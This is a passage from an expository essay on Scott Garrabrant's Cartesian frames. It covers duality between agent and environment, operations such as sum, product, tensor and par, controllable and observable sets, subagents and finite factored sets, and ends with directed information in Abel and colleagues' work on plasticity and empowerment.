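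There is no arrow back from the carrier with a window to the carrier without one. Each world includes the weather, so h would have to send rain to rain and sun to sun. The policy "carry only in rain" would then have to map to a row with an umbrella in rain and no umbrella in sun, but the smaller table has no such row.

Now replace every frame on the ladder with its dual. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D\* to C\*. It has to satisfy the same equation as before, with the two sides exchanged, so no further check is necessary. Every arrow reverses, and because the bystander and the all-powerful agent are duals, the result is another ladder with the same ends:

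bystander → weather facing a carrier with a window → weather facing a carrier without one → all-powerful agent

This order makes sense because the weather, treated as the agent, is in a weaker position against someone who can look outside before acting. Under the definition of a morphism, a gain in strength for an agent is the same thing as a loss for its environment.

Frames and their morphisms form a *category*, a collection of objects with arrows between them that can be combined end to end. In lecture slides on the framework, Garrabrant states as a theorem that this category is isomorphic to its opposite, the category with all the arrows reversed. Any theorem about all frames that refers only to arrows therefore yields a second theorem, with the arrows reversed and agent and environment swapped.

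"At least as strong" describes these arrows imperfectly, because they combine two kinds of strength that can conflict. For example, there are morphisms in both directions between the handshake frame and a smaller frame with one option on each side, even though the smaller frame doesn't allow a handshake. We can get from the handshake frame to the smaller one by assuming that the environment will keep its hand back, which removes an environment option and makes the agent stronger. We can also get there by committing the agent to keep its own hand back, which removes an agent option and makes the agent weaker.

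### Sum and product

Garrabrant defines several ways to combine two frames. The four below form two pairs, and taking the dual swaps the two operations in each pair. As before, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆).

| Operation | Agent options | Environment options |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum**, C ⊕ D | an option from A or an option from B | a pair, one from E and one from F |
| **Product**, C & D | a pair, one from A and one from B | an option from E or an option from F |
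| **Tensor**, C ⊗ D | a pair, one from A and one from B | a morphism from C to D\* |
| **Par**, C ⅋ D | a morphism from C\* to D | a pair, one from E and one from F |

In a sum, the agent chooses which of the two frames to play in, and the environment must have a response ready for either. In Garrabrant's example, Rebecca is considering a chess opening but could also put her plate on the board and have lunch. She has one frame as a chess player and another as an eater, and their sum is the frame of a Rebecca who can do either. If the environment's pair is (e, f), the world is a · e when the agent picks a from A, and b ⋆ f when it picks b from B.

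In a product, the environment determines which of the two frames applies, so the agent needs a plan for each. The pair (a, b) yields a · e when the environment option is e from E, and b ⋆ f when it is f from F.

The umbrella case shows how much depends on who chooses between two frames. It splits into a rain frame and a sun frame, each with a single column and two rows, "umbrella" and "none". Their product has two columns, rain and sun, and four rows, one for each combination of a choice in rain and a choice in sun.

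| Product of the rain and sun frames | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella if rain, umbrella if sun** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **Umbrella if rain, none if sun** | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |
| **None if rain, umbrella if sun** | no umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **None if rain, none if sun** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

This is the frame of the person who looks out of the window, an example Garrabrant also uses. The sum of the same two frames is the frame of the all-powerful agent. It has four rows and one column, because the agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella.

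The identity C & D = (C\* ⊕ D\*)\* relates the operations and resembles De Morgan's law in logic ("p and q" is equivalent to "not (not p or not q)"). We can check it on the rain and sun frames. The dual of the rain frame has one row, "rain", and two columns, "umbrella" and "none". The dual of the sun frame has the same columns and one row, "sun". Their sum puts both rows in one table, with a column for each pair of columns, one from each dual.

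| Sum of the two duals | Umbrella, umbrella | Umbrella, none | None, umbrella | None, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in rain | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in rain |
| **Sun** | umbrella in sun | no umbrella in sun | umbrella in sun | no umbrella in sun |

Transposing this table gives the product, row for row. The same holds for any C and D. C\* has agent options E and environment options A, while D\* has F and B. Each agent option in their sum therefore comes from E or F, and each environment option pairs one element from A with one from B. Swapping the sides gives the options of the product, and the rule for finding the world is the same.

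Duality also turns theorems about the sum into theorems about the product. Garrabrant shows that the agent of C ⊕ D is the weakest agent that is at least as strong as the agents of both C and D. Reversing the arrows shows that the agent of C & D is the strongest agent that is no stronger than either. The person at the window is therefore no stronger than someone in the rain frame alone, because she must also deal with sun.

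### Tensor and par

The tensor represents two agents working as a team. Garrabrant illustrates it with Jack, Kate and Luke, who each vote for or against having a party. Each combination of votes is a world, so there are eight worlds. Jack's frame has two rows for his vote and four columns for the possible votes of Kate and Luke. Kate's frame has the same shape, with Jack and Luke in the environment.

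The team of Jack and Kate has four agent options, one for each pair of votes. Its environment is harder to define, because Jack's environment includes Kate and Kate's includes Jack. An environment for the team consists of a function g that specifies what Kate faces for each vote of Jack's, and a function h that specifies what Jack faces for each vote of Kate's. The two functions must give the same resulting world, so that a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every vote a of Jack's and b of Kate's. This is exactly the condition for a morphism from Jack's frame to the dual of Kate's.

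There are 16 possible functions g and 16 possible functions h, but only two of the 256 pairs satisfy the condition. g must map Jack's vote in favour to an environment in which he votes in favour, which leaves only Luke's vote open. Once we settle Luke's vote there, the condition determines the rest of both functions, so the tensor has two columns.

| Votes in favour | Luke against | Luke in favour |
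|---|---|---|
| **Jack and Kate both in favour** | Jack, Kate | Jack, Kate, Luke |
| **Only Jack in favour** | Jack | Jack, Luke |
| **Only Kate in favour** | Kate | Kate, Luke |
| **Neither in favour** | nobody | Luke |

Transposing the table puts Luke's two votes on the rows and the four combinations of Jack and Kate's votes on the columns, which gives Luke's frame. The frame for the team of Jack and Kate is therefore the dual of Luke's frame.

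This example makes a better case for the symmetric definition than the weather does. Luke's environment consists of two people who can coordinate their votes, and few would object to calling the pair an agent. The dual of Luke's frame describes their joint options without any extra information about what kind of thing they are.

However, the result depends on how much detail the worlds include. If the majority decides and a world records only whether the party takes place, the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames has six distinct columns, one for every way of turning two votes into a decision in which a vote in favour never prevents the party. In one column Jack alone decides, and in another the party is cancelled however he and Kate vote. Only two of the six correspond to Luke's possible votes. The other four appear because the tensor includes every environment compatible with the two frames,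 and the frames contain too little detail to exclude them.

Par is the dual of the tensor: C ⅋ D = (C\* ⊗ D\*)\*. The agent chooses a morphism (g, h) from C\* to D, and the environment chooses a pair (e, f). The resulting world is g(e) ⋆ f, which equals h(f) · e. In the voting example, let one agent be everyone except Jack and the other everyone except Kate. Their frames are the duals of Jack's and Kate's, so their par is the dual of the frame for the team of Jack and Kate, which is Luke's frame. Luke is the only person in both groups.

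The par of Jack's and Kate's own frames has no agent options. An option would have to assign a single world to every pair of environments, one from Jack's frame and one from Kate's. In some pairs, Luke votes in favour in one environment and against in the other, and no world contains both votes.

Garrabrant observes that par becomes trivial in this way whenever some fact about the world is settled outside both agents, and expects to use it rarely. People usually model small agents in large environments. Two agents that don't overlap, which suit the tensor, are much easier to think of than two that together cover everything. Rohin Shah, who summarised the framework for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, made the general point that the environment's version of a notion defined for agents may lack a good philosophical interpretation.

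Par therefore gives some support to the middle position, but the symmetry still saves work. Garrabrant uses a long calculation with triples of functions to prove that the tensor is associative, meaning that the grouping of three frames doesn't matter. The corresponding result for par follows in one line by taking duals, applying the tensor theorem, and taking duals again.

### Chu spaces, games and dualism

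The symmetry in Cartesian frames predates their use in modeling agency. Garrabrant says that Cartesian frames are mathematically identical to Chu spaces, and that the new name reflects an interpretation in terms of agency. Po-Hsiang Chu described the construction behind Chu spaces in an appendix to Michael Barr's *∗-Autonomous Categories* (1979), a book about categories with a built-in duality.

Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher read these objects as games in *Games Semantics for Linear Logic* (1991). The symbols for Garrabrant's four operations come from linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises. A game for Lafont and Streicher consists of a set of strategies, a set of co-strategies and a function that evaluates each pair. They also call the strategies vectors and the co-strategies forms, because the definition generalises finite-dimensional vector spaces, where a linear form assigns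 a number to each vector.

Chu spaces also include topological spaces, which have points on one side and open sets on the other, with each entry recording whether a point lies in a set. The collection of open sets must satisfy conditions that the points need not, such as containing the union of any of its members. Transposing the table therefore doesn't generally give another topological space, although it always gives another Chu space. A requirement on one side likewise removed the formal symmetry in the case of Savage's acts.

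These examples weaken the argument that agency is symmetric because every frame has a dual. Vectors and linear forms have a dual too, and neither acts. A dual shows only that a frame is a table of pairs. The argument for symmetry has to rest on cases such as the three voters, where the swapped table describes something we would recognise as an agent.

Andreas Blass developed a different game interpretation in *A Game Semantics for Linear Logic* (1992). A formula represents a game played move by move between a player and an opponent, and negation swaps their roles. In a sum the player chooses which of two games to play, and in a product the opponent does. The rules for negation treat the two sides alike, but the definition of validity favours the player, because a formula is valid only if the player has a winning strategy under every interpretation of its basic parts.

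Vaughan Pratt applied Chu spaces to the relation between mind and body in *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995). Descartes had struggled to explain how mind and body could affect each other when they were so different. Pratt takes their interaction as basic and derives from it the interactions of bodies with bodies and minds with minds. He defends dualism as an account of how the world is, whereas for Garrabrant the division between agent and environment is relative to a frame and may differ in another frame on the same worlds.

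## What Cartesian frames need the symmetry for

Cartesian frames are formally symmetric only because a frame is just two sets and a function, so every frame has a dual. They do not require the modeller to ascribe choice, belief or preference to the environment. Most of Garrabrant's account of agents, including what an agent can control and observe, does not depend on the dual. Using the dual does shorten some proofs, and it reveals a relation between what an agent observes and what its environment controls.

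### Control and observation

Any set of worlds corresponds to a property that a world may have. For example, the set containing "umbrella in rain" and "no umbrella in rain" corresponds to rain. Garrabrant's slides give four definitions for a frame C = (A, E, ·) and a set S of worlds.

- S is *ensurable* if some agent option leads to a world in S whatever the environment option. In the table, some row lies wholly inside S.
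- S is *preventable* if some row lies wholly outside S.
- S is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- S is *observable* if, for any two agent options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not.

Garrabrant uses controllable sets in place of an agent's outputs and observable sets in place of its inputs. An agent observes rain in this sense if it can make any choice depend on whether it rains, even if it has no eyes.

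The person who decides without looking out of the window can ensure that she has an umbrella and can ensure that she doesn't, so she controls the set of umbrella worlds and its complement. She observes only the empty set and the set of all worlds, both of which every agent observes.

If she looks out of the window first, each of her four policies has a row containing two of the four worlds, and the opposite policy's row contains the other two. This gives her four controllable sets: having an umbrella, not having one, having one exactly when it rains, and having one exactly when the sun shines. She controls no other sets, because she cannot ensure a single world and cannot prevent a set of three. She can also observe rain, because for any two policies she has a policy that copies the first in rain and the second in sun. For instance, combining "always carry" and "never carry" gives "carry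 only in rain".

In the dual of this frame, the weather is the agent and has two options. The row for rain contains both rainy worlds and the row for sun contains both sunny ones, so the weather controls rain and its complement. It observes only the two trivial sets. To observe whether she has an umbrella, it would need an option such as "rain only if she carries an umbrella", but the table has no such row.

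### Why no set is both controllable and observable

An agent cannot make its choice depend on something that the choice itself affects. To observe whether she has an umbrella, the person would need an option that matches "never carry" if she ends up with an umbrella and "always carry" if she ends up without one. No such option exists, because an option that gives her an umbrella would have to match "never carry", which leaves her without one, and an option that leaves her without an umbrella would have to match "always carry", which gives her one.

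The general version is a lemma about columns: if S is observable, every column lies wholly inside S or wholly outside it.

1. Suppose that some column e contains a world outside S, in row a₀, and a world inside S, in row a₁.
2. If S is observable, the agent has an option a that copies a₀ when the result is in S and a₁ when it is not.
3. If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both are impossible.

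If a set is controllable, one row of the table lies entirely inside it and another lies entirely outside it, so every column contains a world in the set and a world outside it. By the lemma, such a set cannot be observable. This proves Garrabrant's theorem that if the environment has at least one option, no set is both controllable and observable. The condition is necessary because an agent with options but no possible environment has a table with no columns, so it vacuously controls and observes every set. By a related theorem, if an agent can both observe and ensure a set, every world in the table belongs to it.

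The proofs of the lemma and of both theorems compare the agent's options with each other. None of them swaps the two sides.

### What the agent observes, the environment controls

The lemma also has a consequence for the environment, because the columns of a frame are the rows of its dual. An agent *nontrivially* observes S if it observes S and the table contains worlds both inside and outside S. Every column then lies entirely inside or entirely outside S, and there is at least one of each. These columns are rows in the dual, so the environment can both ensure and prevent S. An agent's environment therefore controls whatever the agent nontrivially observes.

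Shah similarly says in the *Alignment Newsletter* that an observable property must be completely under the environment's control. He adds that the phrasing is his own and that Garrabrant might not agree with it.

The converse fails in the frame without the window. The weather controls rain, but the person cannot observe it, because she has no option to carry an umbrella only in rain. The environment can also control a property without settling it in every case. Suppose Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority whether to have a party. Kate and Luke can together ensure or prevent the party, so Jack's environment controls it. But if they disagree, Jack's vote decides, so each column where they disagree contains worlds with the party and worlds without it. By the lemma, Jack cannot observe whether there will be a party.

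If the agent doesn't control a property, it doesn't follow that the environment does. In the frame without the window, the set of worlds in which the person is suitably equipped contains "umbrella in rain" and "no umbrella in sun". Each row and each column contains one world from this set and one from its complement, so neither the person nor the weather can ensure the set or prevent it.

These powers vary across the four frames on the umbrella worlds. There are 14 sets of worlds besides the empty set and the full set, and the table gives the number that each side controls or observes in each frame.

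| Frame | Agent controls | Agent observes | Environment controls | Environment observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bystander** | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| **Carrier without a window** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Carrier with a window** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **All-powerful agent** | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

As an agent gets stronger, it controls more sets but does not observe more. The bystander has only one option, so it can make its choice depend on anything and therefore observes everything. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* concedes that this is counter-intuitive, since one might sooner call the bystander blind and the all-powerful agent all-knowing. Garrabrant answers that in a theory of choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on.

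In every row of the table, at least one side observes nothing. The same is true of all frames, so a single frame cannot have both the person responding to the weather and the weather responding to her. Suppose the agent nontrivially observes S and the environment nontrivially observes T. By the lemma applied to the dual, every row of the frame lies wholly inside T or wholly outside it, and there is at least one row of each kind. Because the agent observes S, it has an option that copies a row inside T on the columns inside S, and a row outside T on the remaining columns. This option is a row with worlds both inside and outside T, which contradicts the lemma.

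The formal symmetry does, however, allow the agent to be the observer in one frame and the environment in another, though not both at once. Shah describes a game of chess in which Alice plays white and Bob black. In the frame for the whole game, Alice cannot observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Bob's policies can depend on her first move, so the environment is the observer. If we transfer Alice's first move to the environment, the agent that makes the rest of her moves can observe Bob's reply, and the environment no longer observes anything.

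In control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, control and observation are mirror images of each other, but in Cartesian frames they are not. nLab's *controllability and observability* describes them as dual concepts, one concerning the capacity to control a system's state and the other the capacity to detect it. In a frame, the dual of an agent's control over S is the environment's control over S. The dual of observation is more demanding. Shah reports a definition on which an agent observes S exactly when its frame is the product of two frames, one with S assumed and one with its complement assumed. Taking duals, the environment's frame must then be a *sum* of two frames. For the weather, this means that it can bring rain or sun and that the person has a separate response ready for each. This difference also explains why the relation between observation and control holds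 in only one direction here, whereas Abel and colleagues prove an equality between an agent's plasticity and its environment's empowerment.

### Restricting the options on one side

Four further operations change a frame without changing its set of worlds. Two of them are *committing*, which deletes some of the agent's options, and *assuming*, which deletes some of the environment's. These two are duals, so one can assume something in a frame by swapping the agent and environment, committing the new agent to the remaining options, and swapping back.

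If the person with the window commits to ignoring the weather, she keeps only "always carry" and "never carry", and the number of sets she can control falls from four to two. Assuming can only add to what she controls, because an option that works against every environment also works against any subset of them. Garrabrant illustrates this with a third environment option, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so she can neither prevent a set that contains it nor ensure a set that doesn't, and she controls nothing. If we assume there will be no meteor, she again controls whether she has an umbrella and whether her choice matches the weather.

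Committing affects observation less regularly, because deleting agent options can either create or destroy an observation. A person whose only option is "always carry" vacuously observes whether it rains. If she gains the option "never carry", she loses the observation, because she has no policy that combines the two. She regains it when she adds the conditional policies "carry only if it rains" and "carry only if it doesn't". By contrast, deleting environment options never destroys an observation.

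### Moving a choice across the line

*Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. It sorts the agent's options into groups and lets the environment pick the group. The agent's new options are all the ways of choosing one member from each group.

Shah's example is Alice's decision to cook or eat out. Suppose she has two recipes and two restaurants, so four meals are possible. If we externalize the choice between cooking and eating out, the environment makes that choice, and Alice has four plans, each naming one recipe and one restaurant. The new agent is the part of Alice that carries out a decision made elsewhere, perhaps in another part of her mind.

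*Internalizing* is the dual operation. We sort the environment's options into groups and let the agent pick the group. The environment then has one option for each way of choosing a member from every group. If we internalize the choice between cooking and eating out in Alice's new frame, she can combine either alternative with any of her four plans. This gives her eight options, but each meal appears twice. Garrabrant treats frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows and columns, so Alice has her original four options back.

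Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing the inverse of externalizing, but Shah points out that it isn't always. The umbrella frames are a counterexample. Internalizing the weather in the frame without a window produces the all-powerful agent, which chooses both the weather and the umbrella. Externalizing the weather then gives the environment the choice of rain or sun, and gives the agent an option for every combination of a choice in rain and a choice in sun. The result is the frame *with* a window, in which the person can respond to the weather.

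If we start with the window frame instead, the same two steps lead back to it, because she could already respond to the weather. In another of the equivalent definitions of observability that Shah reports, a property is observable exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it restores the original frame.

The order of externalizing and internalizing also matters. Externalizing something that the environment already determines, such as rain in Alice's frame, changes nothing, but internalizing it afterwards gives Alice control over the rain. So even though the line between agent and environment can be moved, moving a choice across it and back may not restore the original frame.

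### Which results use the dual

The framework's central relation between agents is subagency, and its definition favours the agent's side. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent can choose any world and whose environment has one option. A frame C is a *subagent* of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to one environment option of C, because that option determines which world follows each choice by the agent. So every situation C's agent might face must be one it can face through D.

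Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two special cases. An *additive* subagent has fewer options and the same environment, like the driver who gives up the countryside road. Garrabrant's example in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) is a person who has committed to carrying an umbrella, alongside a counterfactual version who has committed to leaving it at home. A *multiplicative* subagent is a member of a team, such as Jack in the team of Jack and Kate, and its environment includes the other members.

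They prove that every subagent arises from combining these two relations. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then a member of the team that remains. Neither the definition nor the proof of this decomposition uses the dual.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a *sub-environment*, the environment's version of a subagent, by swapping agent and environment. The two notions coincide for teams. For example, Jack is a subagent of the team of Jack and Kate, whose environment is Luke. Jack's own environment consists of Kate and Luke, so Luke is a subagent of the team of Kate and Luke. The proof consists only of regrouping three sets: the member's options, the teammates' options and everything else.

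Commitments provide an example in which subagency is not symmetric between agent and environment, even though the class of frames is. The driver with two roads is a subagent of the driver with three. The corresponding claim about the weather, that weather facing three roads is a subagent of weather facing two, is false. It would require something in the two-road frame to correspond to the countryside road, which gives a payoff of 6 in all weather, but no cell of the two-road table contains a 6.

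A list of the main definitions and results shows where the dual comes in.

| Definition or result | Use of the dual |
|---|---|
| Ensurable, controllable and observable sets | None |
| No set is both controllable and observable | None |
| Committing produces a subagent | None |
| Every subagent arises from a commitment and a team | None |
| Observability as a product of two frames | None needed, since one can define products directly |
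| Sub-environment | In the definition |
| Internalizing produces a larger agent | In the proof |
| Par is associative | In the proof |

The dual shortens the proof about internalizing, for example. Garrabrant and colleagues first show by explicit construction that externalizing produces a subagent. They then prove the result for internalizing in one line, because internalizing in a frame is externalizing in its dual, and team membership looks the same from the agent's side and the environment's. A direct construction would have been longer but not difficult.

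Sometimes the dual extends to environments a concept the theory already has for agents. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020), another of Garrabrant's essays, redefines ensurability through morphisms. An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism to its frame from the frame of a bystander whose world is certain to be in S. Reversing the arrow gives the environment's version, in which the environment can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism from the agent's frame to the frame of an agent that can choose any world in S but none outside it. The second statement follows from the first, but an author interested only in agents could leave it out.

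### Interpreting the environment's side

Garrabrant describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds, and says the theory concerns what agents could do, not what they will or should do. From the first-person perspective, an option on the environment's side represents something the agent doesn't know, and nobody has to have chosen it. This explains his unease about giving the environment a utility function.

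Shah is also uneasy about interpreting the environment's side. Shah considers a frame appropriate for something we model as capable of making choices, because a frame describes agency "from the inside". This condition applies only to the agent, so the dual of an appropriate frame can be inappropriate.

One of Shah's examples is deliberately unnatural. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or do not.

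| Atmosphere frame | Ice melts | Ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap sunlight** | hot | neutral |
| **Do not trap sunlight** | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. It cannot both ensure and prevent the same property, so it controls nothing. The table equals its own transpose, so the same is true of the ice sheets. Shah thinks one should not model the atmosphere as an agent, and chose the example so that readers would attend to the rule rather than their intuitions. But the definition of a frame allows the atmosphere as an agent, and anyone who wants to exclude it has to appeal to a fact about atmospheres that is not in the table.

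### Adding a probability or a utility

A modeller can break the symmetry by adding information to a frame, without changing the definition of a frame. Suppose the person thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. The new model consists of a frame and a probability distribution over the environment's options. Swapping the sides puts the distribution on the agent's options and leaves the environment without one, so the result is not a model of the same kind. The modeller would have to give both sides a distribution, or neither, to restore formal symmetry.

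Committing and assuming would no longer be symmetric in such a model. If the person assumes rain, she has to lower her probability of sun from 0.7 to 0 and raise her probability of rain to 1. If she commits to carrying an umbrella, she has no probability to revise. Merging duplicate columns would likewise mean adding their probabilities, while merging duplicate rows would not involve any. Garrabrant and colleagues leave including probabilities in the theory to future work, and say that it would allow the theory to express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

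Utility breaks the symmetry in a different way. A single utility function assigns a number to each world, and worlds belong to neither side, so swapping the sides still gives a frame with a utility function. But if the function describes whichever side is the agent, the swap makes it describe the other side. Transposing the driver's table, for example, makes the weather the agent and gives it a preference for the driver arriving on time and enjoying the view. If we insist that the utilities remain the driver's, they now belong to the environment, and a model that gives utility only to the agent cannot represent them.

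An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how much one side's preferences can change a frame. A person either asks for chocolate or doesn't, and the environment determines whether the fruit is an apple or an orange and whether there is any chocolate. The person gets chocolate if she asks and there is some, and otherwise gets the fruit. She values either fruit at 2 and chocolate at 3.

| Her enjoyment | Orange only | Apple only | Orange and chocolate | Apple and chocolate |
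|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Do not ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once the cells record only her enjoyment, the first two columns are identical and so are the last two. Merging each pair leaves two environment options, with and without chocolate, and loses nothing that matters to her decision. A shopkeeper who earned more on apples than on oranges would need the four original columns. The simplified frame still has a dual, but the frame's environment includes only the distinctions its agent cares about.

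### Generalised models and factored sets

Two related frameworks drop the division into exactly two sides. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong connected one of them, his generalised models, to Garrabrant's Cartesian frames in *Cartesian frames as generalised models* (2021). A generalised model has a set of features, a set of possible worlds that assign values to those features, and a probability distribution over the worlds. If we include the agent's option and the environment's option as two of the features, neither has a special status, and swapping them only changes their names. The probabilities preserve this symmetry because they apply to whole worlds, not to the environment alone. The drawback is that the distribution may then assign probabilities to the agent's own choices.

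Garrabrant later moved on to *finite factored sets*. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he says he was dissatisfied with treating the function from A × E to W as basic. A frame assumes that the agent's option and the environment's option can be varied independently, and he wanted to derive this independence from something simpler.

A *partition* divides a set into parts that do not overlap. You can think of it as a question, with one part for each answer. A *factorization* is a set of such questions for which every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. The questions "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" factorize the four umbrella worlds. For the person at the window, the questions "Which policy?" and "Which weather?" factorize the set of eight pairs of a policy and a kind of weather. The four worlds form another partition of this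 set, with two pairs in each part.

A factorization is more symmetric than a Cartesian frame. A frame lists the agent first and the environment second, so its dual, which swaps the two, is usually a different frame. A factorization is an unordered set of questions, so there is nothing to swap. It can also have more than two factors. For example, the votes of Jack, Kate and Luke are three factors of the set of eight possible results, and the modeller doesn't have to decide which of the three is the agent.

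Garrabrant's new definition of a subagent adds another symmetry. Suppose one partition represents the choices of a team, another the choices of a member, and a third whatever we care about in the world. The member is a subagent of the team if, once we know what the team does, we learn nothing more about the world from the member's choice. Swapping the member and the world leaves this definition unchanged, though this is a different swap from that of agent and environment. Filan found this symmetry strange and asked whether restricting which partitions count as agents would remove it. Garrabrant replied that it could, but that he saw no good reason to want a restriction, since he was trying to build a theory that did not have to decide which partitions are agents.

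He also said he was more confused about how to define an agent in this framework than he had been before it. He had usually said that "agency is time travel", meaning that the future affects the past through an agent's modelling and optimisation. For example, a person drives to the shop because she is going to eat later, whereas the later effects of rain play no part in causing it.

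## Models of interaction over time: agent and environment as the same kind of process

A Cartesian frame is a table of whole policies that shows which worlds an agent and its environment can produce together, but not how each affects the other from one move to the next. Modeling those effects requires a loop in which the agent and environment are each a process that emits one symbol at a time. Reinforcement learning uses this loop, but researchers usually treat the two sides very differently.

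### A standard environment but no standard agent

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask what the field's standard mathematical models of an environment and an agent are. The question is easy to answer for the environment, whose standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions and rewards, with probabilities for the next state and reward that depend only on the current state and action. Researchers have developed many variants, such as one in which the agent sees only part of the state.

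The second question has no agreed answer. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, is only one procedure that an agent could follow, whereas the MDP covers a broad family of problems. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this imbalance the "environment spotlight" and remark that the field's usual diagram has a box for the agent as well as one for the environment. They want a standard model of the agent, which need not have the same form as the model of the environment.

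The usual pairing of an MDP with a learner whose choices depend on the whole history is also formally asymmetric. If we swap the two, the learner becomes a history-dependent environment, which is not generally an MDP. As with Savage's acts, a condition on only one side is enough to break the symmetry. Reward is another asymmetry, because the environment emits rewards and the agent emits nothing similar.

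### Two functions from histories to symbols

Abel and colleagues drop both requirements in their work on plasticity and empowerment. They model the agent and the environment as functions from histories to probability distributions, over a set A of actions for the agent and a set O of observations for the environment. Both functions can depend on the full history, and neither side has a reward, so exchanging A and O turns agents into environments and environments into agents.

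In the umbrella case, it rains each morning with probability 0.3, and a person looks outside and carries an umbrella only if it is raining. We can swap their roles by relabeling rain as "umbrella" and sun as "no umbrella", and vice versa. The process that was the weather is now a person who takes an umbrella with probability 0.3 without looking outside. The process that was the person is now weather that turns to rain whenever the new person has an umbrella and to sun whenever she doesn't.

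The renaming also reverses the order of play, so the person now moves first instead of the weather. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of order benign, though it changes the numbers slightly.

This model does not include goals. The paper's first author, Abel, suggests in a talk described in Hadi (2026), *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, that one could mark part of each observation as reward and measure how sensitive the agent is to it. He adds that this would not capture whether the agent's influence serves a goal. It would also end the formal symmetry, unless the modeller marked part of each action as a reward for the environment.

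### Directed information

Abel and colleagues use information theory to measure how much each side affects the other. The *entropy* of a random quantity is our uncertainty about it, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* between two quantities, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning one reduces our uncertainty about the other. A vertical bar marks what we already know, so I(X; Y | Z) is the average reduction once we have learned Z.

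Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it cannot separate the agent's influence on the environment from the environment's influence on the agent. Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication (1973) made room for this distinction, and James Massey turned it into a measure called *directed information* in 1990. If the agent moves first in each of n exchanges, the directed information from actions to observations is

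I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the actions so far tell us about the latest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already told us. In the other direction, the agent can respond only to observations from earlier exchanges, so the formula stops one step sooner:

I(O ↪ A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁), for i from 2 to n.

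The hooked arrow marks this delay. Massey and Massey proved in 2005 that the two directions add up to the mutual information between the complete sequences:

I(A ; O) = I(A → O) + I(O ↪ A).

They called this a conservation law. The proof follows the exchange one symbol at a time.

1. Before anyone has moved, both sides of the equation are zero.
2. When a new action arrives, the mutual information rises by what the earlier observations tell us about that action, given the earlier actions. This is the next term of I(O ↪ A).
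3. When the environment replies, the mutual information rises by what all the actions so far tell us about that reply, given the earlier observations. This is the next term of I(A → O).

The two sides of the equation therefore grow by the same amount at every step.

### Copying in three exchanges

Two small cases illustrate the measure. In both, the agent and the environment each have two symbols, 0 and 1, they make three exchanges, and the agent moves first.

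In the first case, the agent tosses a fair coin for each action and the environment repeats the result as the observation. Each action removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the observation that follows it, so the directed information from agent to environment is 3 bits. The agent ignores the observations, so the directed information from environment to agent is 0.

In the second case, the environment tosses the coin and the agent repeats the last symbol it saw. The agent's first action comes before any observation, so we fix it at 0. The second action repeats the first observation and the third repeats the second, so 2 bits flow from environment to agent. The coin tosses don't depend on the agent's actions, so 0 bits flow from agent to environment.

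| Case | Agent to environment | Environment to agent | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Environment copies a coin-tossing agent** | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| **Agent copies a coin-tossing environment** | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The copier is equally accurate in both cases. The missing bit is the environment's third toss, which the agent can't copy because it comes after the agent's last action. If the environment moved first, the copying agent would receive 3 bits and the copying environment 2. Over n exchanges the figures are n and n − 1, so the gap remains 1 bit however long the interaction lasts. According to Hadi, Abel gave the same explanation when an audience member asked him why the law needs two kinds of arrow.

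The choice of arrow matters in calculations. Abel and colleagues write their main definition of plasticity with the plain arrow and allow the hooked one "where needed". The hooked arrow is needed when the agent moves first. In the first case, using the plain arrow from observations to actions would pair each action with the observation that came after it. The result would be 3 bits of influence from the environment on an agent that ignores it completely.

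*Directed Information* (2026) divides the mutual information differently, which makes the role of timing clearer. It splits the total into two delayed flows, each from one side's past to the other side's present, and an instantaneous term for what the two sides share within the same round. In the first case all 3 bits are instantaneous, and in the second both bits are delayed.

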